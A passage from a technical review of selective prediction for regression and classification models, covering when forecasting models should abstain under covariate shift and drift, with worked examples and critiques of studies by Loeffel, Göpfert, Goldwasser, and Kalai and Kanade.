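2. Convert each error to a percentile within its own series.
3. Describe the values just before each date by features such as trend, seasonality and complexity. The window is twice as long as the forecast period.
4. Train a second model to predict the error percentile from these features.
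5. Refuse a new forecast if its predicted percentile is above a threshold.

The percentile in step 2 is

u = (number of other forecasts in the series with a smaller error) / (number of forecasts in the series + 1)

If a series has nine forecasts and one of them has a larger error than six others, that forecast's percentile is 6/10 = 0.6. Percentiles put a series measured in tonnes and a series measured in tourist arrivals on the same scale, so the second model can learn from both. That model's only input is recent values, so it can refuse before the first model makes a forecast.

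On held-out dates from the collections used for training, the rank correlation between predicted and actual percentiles was between 0.71 and 0.90. The correlation dropped when the researchers applied the second model unchanged to a new collection. In some of these tests, a simple score based on how much recent errors had varied ranked the forecasts slightly better. Fine-tuning the second model on 30% of the new collection's forecast dates, all earlier than the test dates, improved the rank correlation in every case and removed the simple score's advantage. So the method needs some outcomes from the new data to transfer well.

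The next table shows the average percentage error, as a fraction, for one of the two forecasting models after fine-tuning. The last four columns are for a target refusal rate of 40%.

| New collection | None refused | Second model | Variation in recent errors | Interval width | Perfect ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tourism, monthly | 0.288 | 0.215 | 0.228 | 0.325 | 0.172 |
| Tourism, quarterly | 0.272 | 0.180 | 0.236 | 0.259 | 0.144 |
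| M1, quarterly | 0.143 | 0.042 | 0.084 | 0.131 | 0.033 |

The second model came closest to a perfect ranking on all three. Its lead was smaller at low refusal rates, and on the M1 series, using the variation in recent errors as the refusal score worked better when 10% of predictions were refused.

Refusing the monthly tourism forecasts with the widest intervals left a worse set of forecasts. If exactly 40% were refused, the weighted average implies an error of about 0.23 on the refused forecasts, compared with 0.325 on those kept. The widths were based on recent errors, and their rank correlation with the error percentiles was −0.27 on this collection, so wider intervals tended to go with better forecasts.

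Percentiles have a drawback for a user with a fixed refusal cost. Suppose forecasts miss by 1% to 2% in town A and by 20% to 40% in town B. Both sets of errors cover the same range of percentiles, so the second model would learn to refuse the 2% misses in town A and accept the 20% misses in town B. This suits a user who can review a fixed share of each town's forecasts, but a user who compares errors with c would have to convert the percentiles back into errors.

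### Comparing past successes with past mistakes

Scores based on distance or density treat any unfamiliar input as risky, which worked poorly on the heart images. Heng and Soh (2025), in *Know When to Abstain*, instead ask whether an input looks more like those a model got right or those it got wrong. They study classifiers, and their ideal score is a likelihood ratio:

s(x) = p_c(x) / p_w(x)

Here p_c is the density of inputs that the classifier labels correctly and p_w the density of those it labels wrongly. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result in statistics, no other rule that refuses the same share of correct predictions lets fewer wrong ones through. Bayes' rule shows why:

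P(correct | x) / P(wrong | x) = s(x) · P(correct) / P(wrong)

The last fraction is the same for every input, so ranking inputs by s(x) is the same as ranking them by the probability that the prediction is correct. Chow's rule uses the same order, so the new part is how to estimate it.

The ratio also suits covariate shift. If some inputs become more common, p_c and p_w change by the same factor at each x, apart from constants. That factor cancels in the ratio, so the ideal ranking stays the same, whereas a ranking by input density can change.

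One of Heng and Soh's estimates uses nearest neighbours. It is the difference between the log distance from a new input to similar training cases that the classifier got right and the log distance to similar cases that it got wrong. They tested it on ImageNet photographs and six shifted versions, including sketches and blurred or otherwise corrupted images, and on product reviews. The table shows the area under the risk–coverage curve, where lower is better.

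| Score | ImageNet and shifted versions | Reviews after a shift |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to training cases | 9.8% | 21.3% |
| Distance to correct and wrong cases compared | 5.9% | 14.2% |
| Margin between the top two classes | 5.7% | 14.1% |
| The last two combined | 5.0% | 13.8% |

Separating correct from wrong cases greatly improved the distance score, but only to the level of the classifier's own margin. Combining the two was slightly better than using either alone.

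A regression model can't use the margin between the top two classes because it has no classes. The likelihood ratio still applies directly if a miss is defined as an error larger than a tolerance ε, and it then ranks inputs by their probability of a miss. That ranking isn't enough under squared loss, which also depends on the size of the error. Two inputs can have the same probability of a miss while one misses by 3 MW and the other by 30 MW.

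The equivalent for squared loss replaces p_w with a density that counts each input in proportion to its loss:

p_loss(x) = r(x) · p(x) / E[r(X)]

The ratio p_loss(x)/p(x) equals the expected loss r(x) up to a constant factor, so it ranks inputs by expected loss. Here too, covariate shift multiplies both densities by the same factor. Estimating both densities from similar past cases gives the weighted average of held-out losses that Li and colleagues use as their reliability estimate, so regression already has a score of this kind. The image benchmark of Gustafsson and colleagues didn't include this score, so it is unknown whether past losses would have separated good from bad predictions on the heart images, where density could not.

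## Does refusing help when the relationship being learned keeps changing?

The models in the last section stayed fixed after training. A model that learns from a stream updates itself after each prediction, once it receives the outcome. If the relation between inputs and outcomes changes, the model will eventually relearn it. Refusing is mainly useful until then, so its value depends on whether the selection function reacts to the change before h adapts.

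### Seven estimates and a majority vote

Loeffel and colleagues designed a reject option that works with any regression model that learns from a stream. They use the tolerance-based cost described earlier, in which only an error larger than ε counts as a miss and costs 1. For each input x, the system works as follows:

1. The current model computes h(x) but does not issue it yet.
2. Seven reliability estimates each give a number for the likely error of h(x).
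3. Each estimate votes to issue the prediction if its number is at or below a threshold. The threshold is ε for estimates in the units of the outcome and ε² for estimates in squared units.
4. The system issues h(x) if at least four of the seven votes are in favour, and otherwise refuses.
5. When the outcome arrives, h updates, whether or not the system issued its prediction.

Because of step 5, refusing does not affect what h learns, so any difference in cost between a model with this reject option and the same model without it comes from the refusals alone. The step also assumes that the outcome becomes known after a refusal.

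The estimates come from a 2008 paper by Rodrigues, Gama and Bosnić. Only one of them uses the model's actual errors. It is the mean squared error over the last k observations:

R_recent = (1/k) · Σ (yᵢ − h(xᵢ))²

Loeffel and colleagues set k = 10. The next two estimates measure local sensitivity, which is how far one made-up observation can move the prediction. The system copies the model, trains one copy as if the outcome at x had been h(x) + δ and another as if it had been h(x) − δ, and asks both for a new prediction at x. It repeats this for five values of δ and computes

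R_spread = (1/5) · Σ (h₊δ(x) − h₋δ(x))

R_shift = (average of all ten new predictions) − h(x)

Suppose h averages the nine most similar past days and forecasts 60 MW. With δ = 2, the made-up day moves the average by a tenth of 2 MW, so the copies predict 60.2 and 59.8, a spread of 0.4. In general, if adding one observation moves the prediction a fraction a of the way toward it, the spread is 2aδ. This expression does not include the model's past errors. A high value means the model has few cases near x.

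The remaining four estimates use the same two summaries, but with a variance in place of the spread. Two add small random amounts to the inputs and record how much the prediction changes. The other two compare h with ten versions of the model trained on different subsets of the stream. The printed formulas for the three shifts have no absolute value, so if they were applied as written, a large downward shift would count as reliable.

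Now suppose a new factory adds 5 MW to the town's demand overnight. Until h adapts, its expected squared error rises from 1 to 26. Four days later it forecasts 60 MW, and the tolerance is 3 MW. With invented but plausible figures, the vote might be:

| Estimate | Value | Threshold | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean squared error, last ten days | 11 | 9 | refuse |
| Local sensitivity, spread | 0.4 | 3 | issue |
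| Local sensitivity, shift | 0 | 3 | issue |
| Altered inputs, variance | 2 | 9 | issue |
| Altered inputs, shift | 0.3 | 3 | issue |
| Resampled models, variance | 4 | 9 | issue |
| Resampled models, shift | 0.5 | 3 | issue |

The system issues the forecast by six votes to one, and demand turns out to be 65 MW. The first estimate was right to vote against the forecast, but it can't prevent a prediction unless three others vote the same way. The others respond to a changed relation only indirectly, after updates have altered h or made the resampled models disagree.

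### Thirty data streams

Loeffel and colleagues tested the method on 25 synthetic streams of 1,000 observations each and five financial ones with between 1,565 and 8,927.

| Streams | Number | What changes | Tolerances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal distributions | 10 | inputs and outcomes together, once | 0.1 and 0.75 |
| Normal distributions | 10 | inputs only, once | 0.1 and 0.75 |
| Friedman's function, a standard test formula | 3 | the relation, two or three times | 1 and 3 |
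| Distance to a plane in eight dimensions | 2 | the relation once, or nothing | 0.02 and 0.08 |
| Share indices, Apple shares, gold, euro–dollar rate | 5 | unknown | 0.00005 to 0.005 |

In the first two groups, the size of the change ranges from slight to almost complete. One Friedman stream changes suddenly in part of the input range, one changes suddenly everywhere and later changes back, and one changes gradually. Ten of the 30 streams have pure covariate shift and one has no shift, so the experiment is only partly about changing relationships.

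The four regression models each handle drift in their own way. IBLStreams predicts from stored cases and discards outdated ones. FIMT-DD grows a regression tree and replaces branches that stop working. AMRules learns a set of rules, each with its own linear formula, and Random AMRules combines several such sets. Loeffel and colleagues set c = 1/2 and kept every model and estimate at default settings. Because some of the estimates use random numbers, they averaged the results over ten copies of the refusing system.

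With small tolerances, refusing lowered the total cost on most synthetic streams and on all five financial ones. The largest reduction was 43%, for IBLStreams on the plane stream with one change. On the same stream, refusing lowered the cost for AMRules by only 3%. With large tolerances, the thresholds were so loose that the system issued nearly every prediction, and costs were about the same as without refusals.

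A 43% reduction in cost is close to the maximum at c = 1/2, which is 50% and would require a selection function that refused every miss and nothing else. But refusing everything also cuts the cost by nearly half if the model nearly always misses. The 43% reduction is larger than refusing everything would achieve only if the model on its own missed less than about 88% of the time.

Loeffel and colleagues compare each model only with itself, but they give full counts for IBLStreams on Apple shares, where the model had to predict the next day's return to within half a percentage point. In their illustration, an investor starts with €10,000, wins €1 for each hit, loses €1 for each miss and pays €0.10 for each refusal. The last two rows of the table are calculated from their counts.

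| Policy | Hits | Misses | Refusals | Cost at c = 1/2 | Final capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always predict | 1,483 | 7,437 | 0 | 7,437 | €4,046 |
| Majority vote | 162 | 533 | 8,225 | 4,645.5 | €8,806.50 |
| Refuse as many at random | 116 | 579 | 8,225 | 4,692 | €8,714 |
| Refuse everything | 0 | 0 | 8,920 | 4,460 | €9,108 |

Coverage was only 8%. The vote picked slightly better predictions, since 23% of those it issued were hits, compared with 17% overall. But random refusals would have achieved 98% of the reduction in penalty. Refusing everything would have been better still, because the 695 issued predictions missed 77% of the time and a refusal is penalized half as much as a miss.

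The tolerances for the other financial streams were also far smaller than an ordinary day's price movement, so those gains may have the same explanation. The conversion used in the earlier option example gives this investor a refusal cost of 0.55. Loeffel and colleagues' rule is never to refuse when that cost is above 1/2, so an investor following it would have ended up with €4,046.

### Did the changes cause the gains?

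The two plane streams are identical up to observation 500, after which the relation changes in only one of them. In the stream where it doesn't change, refusing still helped three of the four models at the small tolerance and two of the four at the large one. A strict tolerance alone can therefore make refusing worthwhile.

Loeffel and colleagues also plotted how much refusing reduced the loss of Random AMRules over time on two streams. On one, refusing helped between observations 250 and 400, before anything had changed. On the other, a Friedman stream, the relation changed suddenly at observation 501, but the loss was identical with and without refusals until about observation 650. The system probably refused nothing during those 150 observations, when refusing should have been most useful. The error window must have filled with large errors soon after the change, so the other estimates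 probably outvoted the one based on that window.

The untuned settings made this more likely. Loeffel and colleagues drew δ from a normal distribution with a spread of 0.1 on every stream, regardless of its units. One observation rarely moves a prediction past that observation, so the local-sensitivity spread can hardly exceed twice δ. On the Friedman streams, where the tolerance was 1 or 3, both sensitivity estimates would almost always have voted to issue the prediction. For Apple shares, the same δ was 20 times the tolerance, so the spread would have exceeded its threshold unless a single observation moved the prediction by only a few percent of the gap between them. That may be one reason the system refused 92% of those predictions.

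The threshold for recent errors is also questionable. The Friedman streams have noise with a standard deviation of 1, so with a tolerance of 1, even a perfect predictor misses 32% of the time. At c = 1/2 it should still answer every input. But the average of its last ten squared errors exceeds ε² = 1 about 44% of the time, so the error window would often count against answering. If errors are normally distributed around zero, the chance of a miss reaches 1/2 only when the mean squared error is about 2.2ε².

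That figure depends on c, whereas Loeffel and colleagues' thresholds depend only on ε, so users with c = 0.1 and c = 0.5 would get the same refusals. Loeffel (2017), in *Adaptive Machine Learning Algorithms For Data Streams Subject To Concept Drifts*, points out that the refusal cost may be unknown or change over time, which makes it unclear when to refuse. These thresholds would stay the same if the cost changed, even if the user knew the new cost.

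Loeffel and colleagues tried eight tolerances on the plane stream with one change to find out how much harm refusing can do. Refusing never raised the average cost for two of the four models. The largest average increase for the other two was 3.78%, for IBLStreams at a tolerance of 0.1. Individual copies varied more. With AMRules at a tolerance of 0.02, refusing lowered the cost by 9.9% in the best copy and raised it by 8% in the worst. A user will normally run one copy, so the 8% matters more to them than the average.

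These losses are small, but the method doesn't limit them. For a model that misses 10% of the time, refusing everything would multiply the penalty by five. The losses stayed small partly because the thresholds rise with the tolerance, so the system rarely refuses when most predictions are good.

### The lag after a sudden change

Even an error window that decides alone reacts late. Return to squared loss, and let e₀ be the expected loss before a sudden change and e₁ the loss after it, until h relearns. Once j outcomes from after the change have arrived, the average over a window of k is about

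((k − j) · e₀ + j · e₁) / k

The system starts to refuse when this exceeds c, which happens when

j > k · (c − e₀) / (e₁ − e₀)

For the new factory, e₀ = 1 and e₁ = 26. With k = 10 and c = 9, j must exceed 3.2, so the system issues four bad forecasts before its first refusal. It is also slow to resume forecasting, because the window still contains the old errors after h has relearned the relation. The system refuses seven good forecasts before the average falls below 9.

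Suppose h takes L days to relearn and then predicts as well as before. Refusing a bad forecast saves 26 − 9 = 17, and refusing a good one wastes 9 − 1 = 8. If L is at least 4, the net saving is

17 · (L − 4) − 8 · 7

This is positive only if h needs eight days or more to adapt. If h needs exactly four, the system issues all the bad forecasts and then refuses seven good ones. A model that adapts quickly can therefore do worse with this kind of reject option, even though each refusal follows a run of real errors.

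A shorter window reduces both lags. With k = 3, the system refuses after one bad forecast and makes three unnecessary refusals at the end, so refusing helps if h needs three days or more. But averages over short windows also vary more by chance. If forecast errors are normally distributed with a mean squared error of 4 on ordinary days, the three-day average squared error exceeds 9 on about 8% of those days, compared with 1.3% for a ten-day average.

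Some delay is unavoidable, as Wang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Outlier Detection and Low-Latency Concept Drift Adaptation for Data Stream Regression*, explain. One large error may be an outlier, such as a faulty sensor reading, or the start of a lasting change, and only later observations can show which. Their system waits for the next observation. If its error is back to normal, the system treats the earlier one as an outlier. Otherwise it passes the errors to a drift detector, which tracks

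S_t = (1 − τ) · S_{t−1} + τ · (R_t − average R)

where R_t is the absolute error and τ sets how much weight recent errors get. The alarm goes off when S has risen far enough above its lowest value so far, and the system then fits a new model to recent data.

Wang and colleagues tested detectors on synthetic streams and measured the mean number of observations between a change and its detection. This delay grew markedly for the Page–Hinkley test, a relative of CUSUM, as outliers became more common, but it stayed short for their own detector. The mean includes only changes that a detector found within 100 observations, so it excludes the changes the detector missed.

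Their system has no reject option, but refusing would make sense after one large error, when it is unclear whether the change will last, because a refusal is easier to undo than discarding the model. With the losses above, refusing the next input lowers the expected loss if the chance of a lasting change is more than 32%, since 0.68 · 1 + 0.32 · 26 is about 9. Wang and colleagues also report prediction errors that exclude detected outliers and changes. The system uses the outcomes to decide what to exclude, whereas a selective predictor has to decide before it knows the outcome, so these errors do not measure selective risk.

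### Classifiers that remember recent cases

*Mitigating Concept Drift via Rejection* (Göpfert, Hammer and Wersing, 2018) tested refusal on classifiers that learn from data streams. Each classifier used one measure of its certainty and refused inputs that scored below a fixed threshold. Across 12 datasets and four classifiers, refusing 10% of inputs raised accuracy on the rest by an average of 3.19 percentage points (range 1.06 to 5.43), and refusing 20% raised it by an average of 5.64 points (range 1.17 to 10.07).

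Whether such gains justify refusing depends on c. A rise of 3.19 points from refusing a tenth of the inputs means accuracy on the refused tenth was 0.9 · 3.19 / 0.1 = 28.7 points below the overall accuracy. If a classifier is right 85% of the time overall, it would have been right on about 56% of the inputs it refused. With a loss of 1 per mistake, refusing them reduces the total loss if c is below 0.44. For the second tenth, the same calculation gives a limit of about 0.31. Göpfert and colleagues chose the thresholds knowing the whole stream, but a user has to set one in advance.

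The four classifiers were an adaptive random forest and three versions of nearest-neighbour classification, which kept different memories of past cases. For the nearest-neighbour versions, certainty is the share of nearby cases that have the predicted label, with closer cases counting more:

certainty(x) = Σ (1/distance, neighbours with the predicted label) / Σ (1/distance, all neighbours)

If three neighbours at distance 1 have one label and two at distance 2 have another, the certainty is 3/(3 + 1) = 0.75.

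Göpfert and colleagues tested classifiers on points from two rectangles, one for each class, that move towards each other, pass through each other and separate on opposite sides. A nearest-neighbour classifier with a fixed window refused more points while the rectangles overlapped, and its accuracy on the rest rose. An online perceptron, which separates the classes with a straight line and adjusts the line after each case, was about as accurate when neither refused, but refusing hardly improved its accuracy.

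The likely reason is that the perceptron's certainty depends only on a point's distance from the dividing line. When the rectangles overlap completely, the classes are indistinguishable, but a point far from the line still gets a high certainty. The nearest-neighbour certainty falls because recent neighbours have mixed labels. Göpfert and colleagues mention that a linear classifier's certainty can't be rescaled online in the usual way. Repeated rescaling could lower all certainties during the overlap, although rescaling at any one moment would not change how the points are ranked by certainty.

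A regression model could use a similar score, the average squared error on recent cases similar to x. This is Li and colleagues' reliability estimate limited to a recent window. Unlike a score based on all recent errors, it would let the model refuse on cold days, when heat pumps have changed demand, and keep predicting on warm ones. But it needs recent outcomes near x, so it would react more slowly to change where inputs are rare.

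Measuring certainty by how well a point's neighbours agree doesn't remove the lag either. If every label flips at once, all the neighbours of a new point still have the old label, so certainty is highest just when the classifier is wrong. Certainty falls as new labels mix with the old ones, then rises again as the old ones drop out of memory. The rectangles moved gradually, so the window had time to update.

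In one stream of outdoor objects, accuracy dropped suddenly between samples 1,700 and 2,200. Refusals peaked at the same time, and accuracy on the answered inputs did not drop notably. Göpfert and colleagues list that stream as having only virtual drift, so it shows only that refusing can help when unfamiliar inputs arrive. Better evidence on changing relations comes from the seven streams with real drift, where accuracy also rose.

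### Refusing where past cases conflict

The Droplets algorithm, which Loeffel, Marsala and Detyniecki introduced in 2015, builds refusal into the classifier. It stores each past case as a sphere around its inputs, labelled with its class. A new input gets the class of a sphere that contains it. If no sphere contains it, the algorithm refuses to predict. This can happen because no past cases fell near the input or because nearby cases have conflicting classes.

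Spheres of different classes can't overlap. Suppose an old sphere has a radius of 0.1, the default in the experiments, and a case of another class arrives 0.02 from its center. The new case's sphere would also have a radius of 0.1, so the two would overlap by 0.1 + 0.1 − 0.02 = 0.18. The algorithm subtracts half of this from each radius, leaving two spheres of radius 0.01 and a large gap around them where it will refuse to predict. After a sudden change, many new cases conflict with old ones, and these gaps spread.

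Loeffel compared Droplets with ten other classifiers on five streams. The table includes DACC, an ensemble that weights its members by recent performance. DACC had the second-best average accuracy on the inputs that Droplets answered. It answers every input, so its accuracy on the inputs that Droplets refused shows how hard those inputs were.

| Stream | Refused by Droplets | Droplets, answered inputs | DACC, same inputs | DACC, refused inputs |
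|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three classes, sudden changes | 15% | 86% | 89% | 71% |
| Six classes, constant drift | 34% | 74% | 71% | 51% |
| Rotating boundary, 15% wrong labels | 25% | 78% | 79% | 76% |
| Paris temperatures | 6% | 84% | 80% | 66% |
| Thirty classes, 12 inputs, constant drift | 98% | 100% | 99% | 89% |

The inputs that Droplets refused were harder for DACC on every stream, though only slightly on the third. The perfect score on the last stream came with too many refusals. Spheres cover little of a 12-dimensional space, so Droplets treated nearly every input as unexplored. A classifier that copied the label of the nearest past case was right on 98.3% of the inputs that Droplets refused, so refusing them would help only if c were below about 0.02.

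Refusals rose sharply right after each sudden change on the first stream, then gradually declined. Loeffel suggests using the refusal rate to detect drift. The rate rises only after conflicting outcomes have arrived, so such a detector would need outcomes as well. But it could show where in the input space the relation has changed.

Droplets has no confidence threshold to set, which Loeffel considers an advantage. Its only adjustable setting is the default radius, and the radius with the highest accuracy also gave the fewest refusals. The lack of a threshold is a drawback for users who know their refusal cost c, because they would want to refuse more often at c = 0.05 than at c = 0.4, and the algorithm has no setting for that.

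### Newer work on regression streams

The main tests above date from 2015 to 2018, and only Loeffel and colleagues tested regression. Their regression models are now old, but newer models would not fix the problems with the voting rule, the thresholds or the missing comparison with refusing everything.

The closest successor is *Reject Options for Incremental Regression Scenarios* (Jakob, Hasenjäger and Hammer, 2022), which compares several ways to refuse when a regression model updates after every observation. In tests on theoretical data and recordings of human motion, one method was clearly the most accurate and efficient. *Incremental Learning in Regression Contexts* (Jakob, 2024) evaluates four ways to refuse. The intended use is an exoskeleton, a powered frame that supports the wearer's legs and has to predict how they will move. The wearer keeps making movements that are new to the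 model, and a wrong prediction could make the frame push the leg at the wrong moment.

*Uncertainty-Aware Ankle Exoskeleton Control* (2025) tested refusal on a working exoskeleton. An ensemble of models estimated how far the wearer was through a step, and the device turned assistance off when a movement looked unlike the training data. As wearers switched between familiar and unfamiliar tasks, the device achieved an F1 score of 89.2 out of 100, which combines the share of alarms that were correct with the share of relevant cases it caught. The score measures how well the device recognized unfamiliar movements, a form of covariate shift. It doesn't measure how large the errors would have been without refusals, or whether the device would react if the same movement began to need different support.

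Other recent work improves methods that a refusing system could use. Sun (2025), in *Improving Ensembles and Prediction Intervals for Machine Learning on Data Streams*, develops methods for drifting streams, including a regression model that combines nearest neighbours with an adaptive forest. Intervals that keep adjusting to recent errors could supply a refusal score, although they would react late for the same reason as an error window. *Continual Learning for non-stationary regression via Memory-Efficient Replay* (2026) reports that most research on learning new relations without losing old ones has dealt with classification, and that regression remains under-explored. A model that keeps an old relation in memory can return to it quickly when it recurs, which shortens the period in which refusing could help.

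## What can be guaranteed when test inputs may come from anywhere?

A refusal score can work well on one kind of shift and badly on another, as it did with the images and the film ratings. Some theorists have looked for guarantees that hold for every distribution of new inputs. A model that must always answer cannot have such a guarantee. Suppose the training data for a demand model stop at 35 °C, and two functions fit those data equally well. At 41 °C, one gives 70 MW and the other 90 MW. Whatever the model predicts, it will be at least 10 MW off if one of these functions is correct, which is a squared error of at least 100. If every day in use is that hot, the average loss is also at least 100, and more data from cooler days would not help. If the model can refuse to predict on those days, each refusal gives a loss of c, whichever function is correct.

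A model can also fail on inputs that look familiar. A good classifier may be wrong on only one image in a thousand, but new inputs may concentrate on those images. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of spammers who look for an explicit image that a filter misses and can then send it repeatedly. A selection function that the modeller fixes in advance gives no protection, because the spammers can search for errors among the inputs it accepts. The modeller therefore also needs to see the new inputs, though not their outcomes, before choosing which to refuse.

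### Two limits for classifiers

Goldwasser and colleagues study classifiers with two classes and no noise in the labels. The learner receives n labelled inputs from the old distribution P and n unlabelled inputs from the new distribution Q. It returns a predictor h and a selection function g. In what they call PQ learning, the sum of two rates must be small with high probability:

Pr_P[g(X) = 0] + Pr_Q[g(X) = 1 and h(X) ≠ f(X)] ≤ ε

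where f is the true function. The first rate is the share of inputs from P that the model refuses. The second is the share of inputs from Q that it answers wrongly.

It may seem odd to limit refusals under P when the model will be used on Q. But no general limit under Q is possible, since a model that meets only 41 °C days may have to refuse them all. The limit under P rules out the trivial solution of refusing everything, and it carries over to Q as far as the two distributions overlap:

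Pr_Q[g(X) = 0] ≤ Pr_P[g(X) = 0] + TV(P, Q)

Here TV is the total-variation distance between P and Q for a single input.

The error rate in this definition is the share of all new inputs that the model answers wrongly, so it differs from selective risk, which counts only the inputs the model answers. A model that answers 2% of new inputs and gets half of those wrong has an error rate of 1% but a selective risk of 50%.

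The unlabelled test inputs matter, for example, when a classifier has to learn an interval on a line, with inputs inside the interval positive and all others negative. If some training inputs are positive, the ends of the interval must lie in the two gaps between the outermost positives and their negative neighbours, so the model can refuse inputs in those gaps and answer the rest. If all the training inputs are negative, the interval could lie in any gap between neighbouring inputs, and refusing in every gap would mean refusing almost everything. A model that has the test inputs can refuse only in gaps that contain more than k of them and answer "negative" elsewhere. The interval fits inside a single gap, so at most k answers are wrong.

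Goldwasser and colleagues' algorithm, Rejectron, extends this idea to other classes of functions:

1. Train h on the labelled data.
2. Search for another classifier in the class that agrees with h on all the training data but disagrees with it on as many of the accepted test inputs as possible.
3. If the two disagree on more than a share ε of the test inputs, refuse every input on which they differ and return to step 2.
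4. Otherwise, stop.

Each round newly refuses more than a fraction ε of the test inputs, so there are fewer than 1/ε rounds. When the search stops, the accepted inputs on which h disagrees with the true function f make up at most a fraction ε of all test inputs. Otherwise the search would have continued, because f is itself a classifier that fits all the training data. The algorithm never refuses a training input, and a rule built from so few classifiers is simple enough that it rarely refuses new inputs from P either.

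The exact guarantee depends on the VC dimension d, the largest number of inputs to which the class can assign every combination of labels. It is 2 for intervals. With probability at least 1 − δ, the error rate under Q is at most 2ε and the refusal rate under P at most ε, where

ε = √(8d · ln(2n)/n) + 8 · ln(16/δ)/n

For intervals, 100,000 inputs of each kind and δ = 0.05, this limits errors to 8.9% and refusals to 4.5%.

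Goldwasser and colleagues also prove that, for some classes, no method can get the sum of the two rates below a constant times √(d/n). Suppose d = 1, n = 10,000 and all new inputs fall in a region that contains 1% of the old ones. About 100 training cases come from that region, enough to learn the function there with an error rate of roughly 1%. A model that answers in the region may therefore be wrong on about 1% of new inputs, while a model that refuses the whole region also refuses 1% of old inputs.

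In a small experiment, a classifier trained on lower-case handwritten letters was tested on a mixture of lower-case and capital letters. A variant of Rejectron that uses no labels refused mostly capitals, and accuracy on the rest was high. Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan (2022), in *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift*, list obstacles to wider use of Rejectron: it handles only two classes, has no safeguard against overfitting, and needs each of the n labelled training cases repeated about n times, so 10,000 cases become about 100 million rows. They replace the copies with weights and train neural networks or boosted trees to disagree with the classifier h on the new inputs. They use the amount of disagreement mainly to detect harmful covariate shift, sometimes from as few as ten inputs.

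### Refusing against the worst consistent function

In *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples* ("OOD" stands for "out of distribution"), Kalai and Kanade (2021) return to a fixed penalty c for each refusal, and their method covers regression. The modeller has n labelled training cases, n unlabelled test inputs x₁, …, xₙ and a predictor h fitted to the training data, and must choose the probability gᵢ of answering each input xᵢ.

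The method starts from V, the set of all functions in the class that are consistent with the training data. Without noise, these are the functions that reproduce every training outcome. With noisy outcomes there may be no such function, so V contains every function u whose predictions on the training inputs x̄ᵢ are close to those of h:

(1/n) · Σ (u(x̄ᵢ) − h(x̄ᵢ))² ≤ ε

The limit ε shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. Kalai and Kanade prove that the true function f then belongs to V with high probability. If f were equal to some u in V, the average cost on the test inputs would be

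C(u, g) = (1/n) · Σ [gᵢ · (u(xᵢ) − h(xᵢ))² + c · (1 − gᵢ)]

The modeller does not know which u is the true one, so the method chooses the refusals that make the worst case as cheap as possible:

minimize over g the maximum over u in V of C(u, g)

Kalai and Kanade call this min-max abstention. Their central observation is that the problem depends only on h, V, c and the test inputs, all of which the modeller has, and not on f, P or Q. Someone who knew f, P and Q could choose different refusals but could not lower this worst-case value.

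The loss measures only the gap between h's prediction and the true mean outcome and excludes noise, as in the expected-regret rule of Franc and Paplham.

### A blind spot with 10% of the inputs

Kalai and Kanade illustrate the method with test data in which 90% of inputs follow the training distribution and 10% fall in a "blind spot" that the training data miss. Suppose the blind spot consists of days above 35 °C. Of 100 test days, 90 are cooler, five are at 36 °C and five at 41 °C. The consistent functions differ from h by up to 0.5 MW on the cooler days, 1 MW at 36 °C and 10 MW at 41 °C, and one of them reaches all three limits. With c = 4, the worst-case costs are:

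| Policy | Calculation | Worst-case average cost |
|---|---|---|
| Answer every day | (90 · 0.25 + 5 · 1 + 5 · 100)/100 | 5.28 |
| Refuse every day | 4 | 4.00 |
| Refuse all days above 35 °C | (90 · 0.25 + 10 · 4)/100 | 0.63 |
| Refuse only the 41 °C days | (90 · 0.25 + 5 · 1 + 5 · 4)/100 | 0.48 |

Min-max abstention chooses the last policy. This policy does better than refusing every input in the blind spot, even when the modeller knows exactly where the blind spot begins, because the training data allow good enough predictions for the 36 °C days.

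The method also differs from El-Yaniv and Wiener's approach for data without shift, which refuses wherever consistent functions disagree. Suppose one consistent function differs from h by 2.5 MW on a windy day and equals h on a humid day, while another equals h on the windy day and differs by 2.5 MW on the humid day. Each day alone has a worst-case loss of 6.25, more than the loss of c = 4 for refusing. But only one function can be true, so answering on both days gives a total loss of at most 6.25, while refusing on both gives 8. Kalai and Kanade note that refusing at every disagreement can mean refusing all test inputs, even when P and Q are the same.

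### The bound for linear regression

For linear regression, Kalai and Kanade assume that f(x) = w · x, that the inputs and w have length at most 1, and that outcomes lie between −1 and 1. The expected cost of min-max abstention is then at most

c · TV(P, Q) + κ · log n/√n

where κ is a constant. The first term is the price of the shift. In the example it is 4 · 0.1 = 0.4, the cost of refusing the whole blind spot. The second term is what the modeller would pay for limited data even without a shift, and it does not depend on the number of input variables.

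The key lemma is easiest to prove for an adversary. Nature draws n ordinary test inputs z₁, …, zₙ from P, and the adversary replaces some of them with anything at all to produce the actual inputs x₁, …, xₙ. Let M be the set of replaced inputs and g\* the solution of the min-max problem. The argument has three steps:

1. The actual cost of g\* is at most its worst-case cost, because f is in V.
2. That worst-case cost is at most the worst-case cost of refusing exactly the inputs in M, because g\* minimizes the worst case over all choices.
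3. Refusing M costs c · |M|/n, plus the worst-case loss on the inputs that the adversary left alone. This loss is at most the worst-case loss on all of z₁, …, zₙ, because adding the missing terms cannot lower a sum of squares.

The modeller never finds out which inputs are in M. It is enough that refusing M was one of the options.

To apply the adversarial result to a shift from P to Q, Kalai and Kanade draw each xᵢ from Q and keep it as zᵢ with probability min(1, P(xᵢ)/Q(xᵢ)). Otherwise they draw a replacement from the inputs more common under P than under Q. The points z₁, …, zₙ follow P exactly, and the expected share of replaced inputs is TV(P, Q). The lemma gives the first term of the bound, and the second comes from a standard limit on how far functions in V can differ from h on new inputs from P.

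Refusing every input is also an option in Step 2, so if f is in V, the method's loss is at most c, plus a small computational error.

The second term is large, which seriously limits the guarantee. With the constants in the proof, it is about 152/√n at 95% confidence. Rescaling demand from 40–80 MW to the range −1 to 1 turns a refusal cost of 4 into 0.01. Even without a shift, it would then take more than 231 million training cases for the bound to fall below the cost of refusing everything. The method may do much better than its bound, but Kalai and Kanade report no experiments.

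The bound also holds only on average over test sets. If 10% of inputs fall in the blind spot, a test set of 100 will sometimes contain 15 or 16 such inputs. Kalai and Kanade prove for classifiers that this variation can add at least c/√n to the loss, with a probability that does not shrink as n grows.

### When total variation overstates the need to refuse

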